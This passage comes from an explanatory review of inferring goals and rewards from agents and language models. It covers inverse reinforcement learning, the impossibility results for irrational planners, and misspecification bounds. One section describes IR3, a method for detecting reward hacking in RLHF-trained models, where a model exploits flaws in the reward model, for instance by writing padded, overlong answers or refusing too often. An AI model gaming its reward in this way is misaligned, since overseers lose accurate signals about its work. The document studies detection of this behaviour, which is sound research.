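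Joselowitz and colleagues also ran the method on models whose text was about as toxic after RLHF as before. For the smaller model, the inferred reward did no better than chance. Training was presumably still meant to reduce toxicity, but the models' behaviour showed little trace of that aim for the method to find.

The fitted reward was not unique here either. The researchers saved a version of it after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of these performed similarly well while giving quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it could reflect the variety of human preferences. But the model had been trained on a single known reward, so the variety came from the fitting method.

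### Comparing a model before and after training

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to detect reward hacking using a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, for instance by writing longer answers that are no better.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the original model's probability of output *y* to prompt *x*, let π₁ be the trained model's, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy for reward *R*, then

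π₁(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/λ) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Boltzmann rationality with the original model as the starting point. Rearranging gives

*R*(*x*, *y*) = λ ln(π₁(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the original model gives a long answer 20 percent of the time and a short one 80 percent, and training changes these rates to 60 and 40 percent. The long answer becomes three times as likely and the short one half as likely, so the reward for the long answer is higher than for the short one by λ ln 6, or about 1.8λ.

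To estimate these ratios, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the one output from the trained model among four from the original. The score the network gives each output is the inferred reward. They tested this on versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained a fresh copy of the original model on each inferred reward. When GPT-4 compared the copy's outputs with those of the model whose reward had been inferred, it chose the copy's in 46 to 49 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected of identical models.

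They then split the inferred reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a model that wrote overlong answers, 22 features contributed unusually strongly to the reward on hacked outputs. These features responded to wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding. In a model that refused too many requests, penalising such features during further training cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 23.4 to 8.2 percent.

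The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacked, so Beigi and colleagues are only partly right that it found these patterns without being told what to look for. They acknowledge that needing labelled examples limits the method's use against unexpected kinds of hacking.

### What the inferred reward describes

The correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 are good evidence that the contrastive method recovers much of the training objective. But the formula assumes that training came close to the best possible policy for the reward. It treats the training process as the optimiser, not the model. The inferred reward can therefore match the training objective even if the model has no goal.

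The inferred reward always summarises how behaviour changed, because any two models that can produce the same outputs have a ratio of probabilities for each output. If someone altered a model to add a caveat to most of its answers, the formula would return a reward for caveats, even though no reward was involved in the change. Training a copy on the inferred reward doesn't show that a reward was involved, since an accurate summary of the change should reproduce it whatever the cause. The summary is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what RLHF did to a model.

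Researchers could check whether a goal explains the overlong answers by using Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking, with opposite claims about whether graders prefer long or short answers. A model seeking high scores should write shorter answers if it believes graders prefer them, while a model with a habit of padding should write long answers either way. Without this experiment, the same inferred reward for length would fit both models.

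## Inferring goals from agents that follow heuristics

The near-optimality assumption fails for an agent that follows a heuristic, because such an agent repeatedly makes the same mistakes. For example, a shopper who wants the longest plank might pick whichever one is labelled in the larger unit, and so take a 1.2 m plank over a 300 cm one every time. An observer who assumes that the shopper chooses better options more often will conclude that the shopper wants a short plank, and will grow more confident of this with each visit.

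One possible remedy is to infer both what the agent wants and how well it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function *R* paired with a planner *p*, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*), so any pair that produces this policy is a candidate explanation.

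Take the earlier fork, with food on the right and water on the left, and an agent that always turns right. The experimenter swaps the food and water, and the agent still turns right. Here are four pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for turning right, 0 for turning left | It never makes a mistake |
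| Indifferent: turns right whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | It has nothing to gain or lose |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for turning right, 0 for turning left | It always makes the worst choice |
| Habitual: goes where the thing it wants used to be | 1 for food, 0 for water | It makes a mistake after the swap |

Many people would use the last pair to describe an animal that behaved like this. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three degenerate. An observer can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the agent, by copying the agent's behavior into the reward or the planner. They match the policy in every situation, so no further observation can rule them out. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguity described earlier, which shrinks when an observer sees a near-optimal agent in more environments.

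Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

Suppose the agent at the fork wants food, wants water or doesn't care. It has four possible policies, because it can turn left or right before the swap and left or right after it. A planner assigns one of these policies to each of the three rewards, so there are 4³ = 64 possible planners. Whichever reward the agent has, 16 of the 64 make it turn right both times. An observer who starts out considering all 64 equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward from seeing the agent turn right twice.

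Anyone who acts on the agent's behalf without knowing its goal may choose badly. Suppose a robot must bring the agent either food or water, each worth between −1 and 1 to it. If the robot always brings food, it could do 2 points worse than the best choice. If it tosses a coin, its worst expected loss is 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

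### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy. Any pair that fits contains a description of the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the shortest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits, and converting it to the policy and then to a degenerate pair takes another 100, then each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

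A similar argument applies to reversed goals. Negating both the planner and the reward in any pair gives another pair that fits the same behaviour. An agent that skilfully seeks food can then be described as one that hates food and is very bad at avoiding it. The two minus signs add very little code, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

One could reject some of the argument's premises. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short.

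An explanation can be nearly the simplest and still not be the preferred one, because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a program for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the shortest, and 100 bits shorter than a degenerate one, it would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. So the argument also requires the sensible pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They support the conjecture with facts about people. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about which choices count as mistakes, so a description that matches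 one person's judgement contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

The conjecture is plausible for people but much less so for the corner-seeking mouse. The shortest description of the mouse's policy across all possible arrangements of walls may be "find the shortest route to (5,5)", which already includes a planner and a goal. Simplicity would then favour the sensible pair, though not decisively over its reversed version.

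Other measures of complexity don't obviously help. Penalising slow planners might not exclude the greedy pair. Its planner checks each action to see whether the policy would take it, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner can save this time by recognising this kind of reward and running the policy directly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

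They conclude that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

### Looking at the weights

The theorem concerns an observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly but knows nothing about how the agent computes it. Researchers studying a neural network also have its weights and often a record of its training. An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann illustrates what access to the mechanism can add.

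Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain her call. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that she is probably behind.

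Someone who could inspect her algorithm could tell the two apart. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 0.5. In the other, it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below 0.5. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. If it represented her chance of losing, the conclusion would be reversed.

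A network's activations aren't labeled, but experiments can show what they represent. A researcher could deal Alice many different hands and check whether the number rises with her actual chance of winning. If it does, patching the number to 0.9 should make the money-seeker call and the flatterer fold. These experiments use more information than the theorem allows, as do the experiments that edited the Sokoban network's plans.

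The degenerate explanations also matter less for the question of what a network computes. Suppose someone redescribes the corner-seeker as an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The planner must still contain a route search and the coordinates (5,5), because otherwise it would not produce the right moves around new walls. The redescription changes which part is called the "goal" but not whether the network selects moves by where they lead. The theorem is a greater obstacle for someone who wants to serve an agent's interests, because they have to separate what the agent wants from its mistakes in pursuing it.

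Training records narrow the choice in a different way. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that resource rationality could in theory constrain the planner by explaining human biases as optimal in an ancestral environment. They consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they reject the assumption it requires, that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Much of the practical difficulty disappears for a small network, because researchers can rerun its training environment as often as they like. The assumption about goals is still a problem, because taking the network's goal to be its training objective would assume the answer the researcher is looking for. The fixed rule and the corner-seeker also have identical training records, so those records can't be used to choose between them.

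### How far a wrong model leads the observer astray

Most IRL methods get around the theorem by choosing a planner in advance, such as Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward. The inferred reward then depends on how closely the real agent matches the chosen planner. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches still lead to an acceptable inferred reward. Their lenient test requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their strict test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

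| Assumed model | Mismatches that pass the lenient test | Mismatches that pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong value of β, the reliability of choice |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong weight on entropy, and others that are hard to describe simply | a wrong weight on entropy |

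Under the lenient test, assuming Boltzmann rationality can work even when an agent's choices deviate a lot from it. Suppose an agent has three options worth 3, 2 and 1, and chooses them 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time. It chooses the worst option more often than the middle one, which no Boltzmann-rational agent would do. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best option but ranks the other two in the wrong order, which matters only if the best option becomes unavailable.

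Agents that follow heuristics often fall outside even this broad class. On the walled grid, a mouse heading for the corner should go left at (4,3), but the fixed rule always sends it right. Because the mouse never takes the best action there, the guarantee for agents that merely choose noisily doesn't apply.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how actions change the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a small mistake might still cause only a small error, using a measure of the distance between two rewards. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can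 guarantee an error below 0.5.

An example with two routes, adapted from the paper's appendix, shows how this happens. The direct road from home to town earns 1. A detour through a village earns nothing on the first leg and 1 on the second. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the detour at 0.99, so it prefers the direct road. Adding 990 to the first leg and subtracting 1,000 from the second leaves the detour's value at 990 + 0.99 × (−999) = 0.99, so the agent behaves the same way and no observer can tell which of the two rewards it has. With a discount factor of 0.98, the direct road is still better under the first reward, but under the second the detour is worth 990 − 979.02 = 10.98. An observer who assumes 0.98 infers the same reward from the agent's behaviour in either case, and that reward can't be close to both. If the assumed discount factor is off by only 0.001, adding 9,900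 and subtracting 10,000 has much the same effect.

An observer's mistaken probabilities cause trouble in the same way. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability is worth nothing on average, the same as not betting. An observer who thinks it wins 51 percent of the time would value it at 20.

Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to wrong conclusions about an agent's goal. If an agent turns right 50.1 percent of the time instead of 49.9 percent, its apparent preference switches from left to right. The preference is weak either way, so this example isn't alarming in itself. But Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a reward can consist mostly of large gains and losses that cancel out.

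These are worst-case results, and a reward of 990 followed by a loss of 999 would be a strange goal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived counterexample can break their guarantee, and that ruling out such rewards in advance could restore it. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But the observer must know that the true reward is of the permitted kind. In their longer 2024 treatment, they add that the negative results need so few assumptions that they probably apply to most new behavioural models too. They leave open whether similar results hold for agents that dislike risk, or for agents with hyperbolic discounting, whose impatience is strongest for immediate rewards.

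Researchers who study a trained network know the discount factor used in training and often have the simulator. This only partly helps them infer the network's goals, because the network acts on what it has learned about the environment, which may differ from the simulator. The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model often lacked walls that were on the real grid. An observer who assumed that the model's map included those walls would misinterpret its moves.

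### Mistakes that reveal more than optimal choices

A bias that the observer understands can be an advantage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased agents by altering the equation that an optimal agent uses to value a state:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ over *s*′ of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · (*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)).

Each bias alters one part of the agent's planning. A noisy agent favours better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, an optimist overestimates the probabilities of good outcomes, a loss-averse agent exaggerates negative rewards, and a short-sighted agent counts only the next few steps. Chan and colleagues tested eight biases at various strengths in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible rewards. The observer knew the agent's bias and calculated the probability of each reward after watching for up to 30 steps.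 For seven of the eight biases, an agent with the bias at some strength revealed more about its reward than an optimal agent did.

In a small grid with icy squares and holes, a large reward of 4 lies beyond a detour around a hole, and a smaller reward nearby is worth either 1 or 0. The optimal agent heads for the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its path what the small reward is worth. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward when it is worth 1. The short-sighted agent does worse, but an observer can learn more about the small reward's value from its behaviour.

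The effect also appeared in a driving simulation in which the driver could have any of four rewards. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the reward. One who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none, because all four rewards led to similar driving.

The advantage disappears if the observer misunderstands the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In the icy grid, this observer sees the short-sighted agent take the nearby reward and infers that the distant one can't be worth much more. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another did less harm than assuming none.

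These experiments are encouraging for observers of people, but they don't cover every heuristic. All eight biases modify a calculation that starts from the agent's reward, so the agent's behaviour can vary with that reward. A fixed rule corresponds to the indifferent planner, which behaves the same whatever the reward is, so even an observer with a perfect model of that planner would learn nothing about its reward.

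### Repairs and what they assume

The most direct fix is to include a known bias in the observer's model of the agent. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for agents that discount hyperbolically, inferring the bias and the preferences together. Suppose someone values a reward of size *r* that is *t* minutes away at *r*/(1 + *t*). They are walking to a restaurant worth 10 that is six minutes from home, and after five minutes they will pass a bakery worth 6. At home, the restaurant is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and the bakery 6/6 = 1, so they plan to eat at the restaurant. At the bakery door, the bakery is worth 6 and the restaurant 10/2 = 5, so they go in. Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values would stay the same throughout the walk, so an observer who assumed it would have to treat the change of mind as noise. The fix works if the agent's true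 bias is among those the observer considers, but it can't detect a bias that nobody has thought of.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data instead. To resolve the ambiguity, they assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward on some tasks or that the agent is close to Boltzmann-rational. According to Chan and colleagues, this had very limited benefit over simply assuming Boltzmann rationality, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of the neural network they used to model the planner.

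A researcher could train many networks on different known rewards and learn how the reward determines the policy. The "planner" learned this way would include the training process, so when applied to a new network, it would estimate the reward used in training, which the network may not pursue.

Another approach is to assume that the agent plans with limited effort. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled agents that search for a plan within a budget, carry out part of it and then search again. A wrong turn can then count as evidence for a goal, because it may be a sensible first step in an incomplete plan. This approach would suit the corner-seeker that can look only eight moves ahead, which fails from the start of the walled grid but succeeds from (4,3). One goal and one search limit explain both results, whereas an observer who assumed unlimited planning would struggle to explain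 the failure. The method depends on choosing roughly the right kind of search. The Sokoban network extends paths from both ends at once, so an observer who assumed that it searches only forwards from the player might attribute some of its detours to the wrong cause.

Inverse rational control, which Minhae Kwon and colleagues extended to continuous tasks in 2020, attributes an agent's mistakes to its beliefs. It assumes that the agent acts optimally given its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and infers that model along with the reward. But different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behavior. Someone who walks to a closed shop may think it is open or may enjoy the walk. Probes could provide an independent check on a network's beliefs. When Arghal and colleagues compared the language model's actions with the map decoded from it, most of its mistakes in full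 mazes weren't optimal on that map, so false beliefs of the kind the probe could read don't explain them.

### Allowing for an agent without a goal

These repairs all assume that there is a goal to find. In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg proposed testing that assumption by comparing two ways to explain a system, as an agent that pursues some goal or as a device that simply maps inputs to outputs. Langosco and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to score the gridworld paths described earlier.

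Suppose an animal at the fork turns right on nine of ten turns before the swap and nine of ten after it. These 20 turns are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as probable for a device that turns right 90 percent of the time as for an agent that goes to the food 90 percent of the time. They are also about 1,600 times as probable for the device as for an agent with no preference between food and water.

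However, an agent that wants to be on the right-hand side would act the same way as the device, so an observer can choose between the two explanations only by their prior probabilities. The explanation that assumes such an agent is the greedy one in the table of degenerate pairs. The test is therefore informative only if the observer limits the goals an agent may have, for example to reaching places or objects, and includes situations where agents with those goals would act differently from the device.

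A similar issue arises when researchers infer values from what language models write. Sonia Murthy and colleagues did this in 2025 with a cognitive model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs being informative against sparing the listener's feelings. Suppose a friend asks about a bad cake. "It was terrible" scores 1 for information and 0 for kindness, and "it was lovely" scores the reverse. If *w* is the weight on information and β the reliability of choice, the odds of the honest answer are

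exp(β · (*w* − (1 − *w*))).

If a model gives the honest answer 80 percent of the time, *w* is 0.85 with β = 2 and 0.67 with β = 4. The exact weight depends on the assumed β, but information counts for more in both cases. Skalse and Abate found that Boltzmann rationality tolerates this kind of error in β.

Murthy and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more weight to information than to feelings by default, and that the weights shifted as expected when prompts told the models to prioritise one or the other. The weights therefore describe more than a fixed habit of bluntness. But a model could also have learned from its training text how people write when asked to be kind, and the formula would then assign it a weight on kindness even if it never weighed kindness against information. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case where the usual kind phrases hurt the listener,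 such as a conversation with a friend who hates flattery. The model should drop the compliments if it chooses words for their effect, and keep them if it is reproducing a familiar style.
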